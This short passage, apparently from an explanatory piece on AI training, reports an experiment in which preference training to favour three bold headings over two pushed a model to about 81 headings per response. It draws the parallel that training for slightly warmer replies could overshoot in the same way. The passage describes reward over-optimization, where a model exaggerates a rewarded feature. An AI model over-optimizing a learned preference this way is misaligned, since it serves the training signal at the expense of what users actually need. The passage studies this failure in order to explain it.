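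In another experiment, they took a model that used about six bold headings per response and trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. Imitating the three-heading responses would have reduced the average to 4.4. Learning the preference raised it to 81, and in some responses nearly every word was a heading. Training a model to prefer slightly warmer replies could overshoot in the same way.
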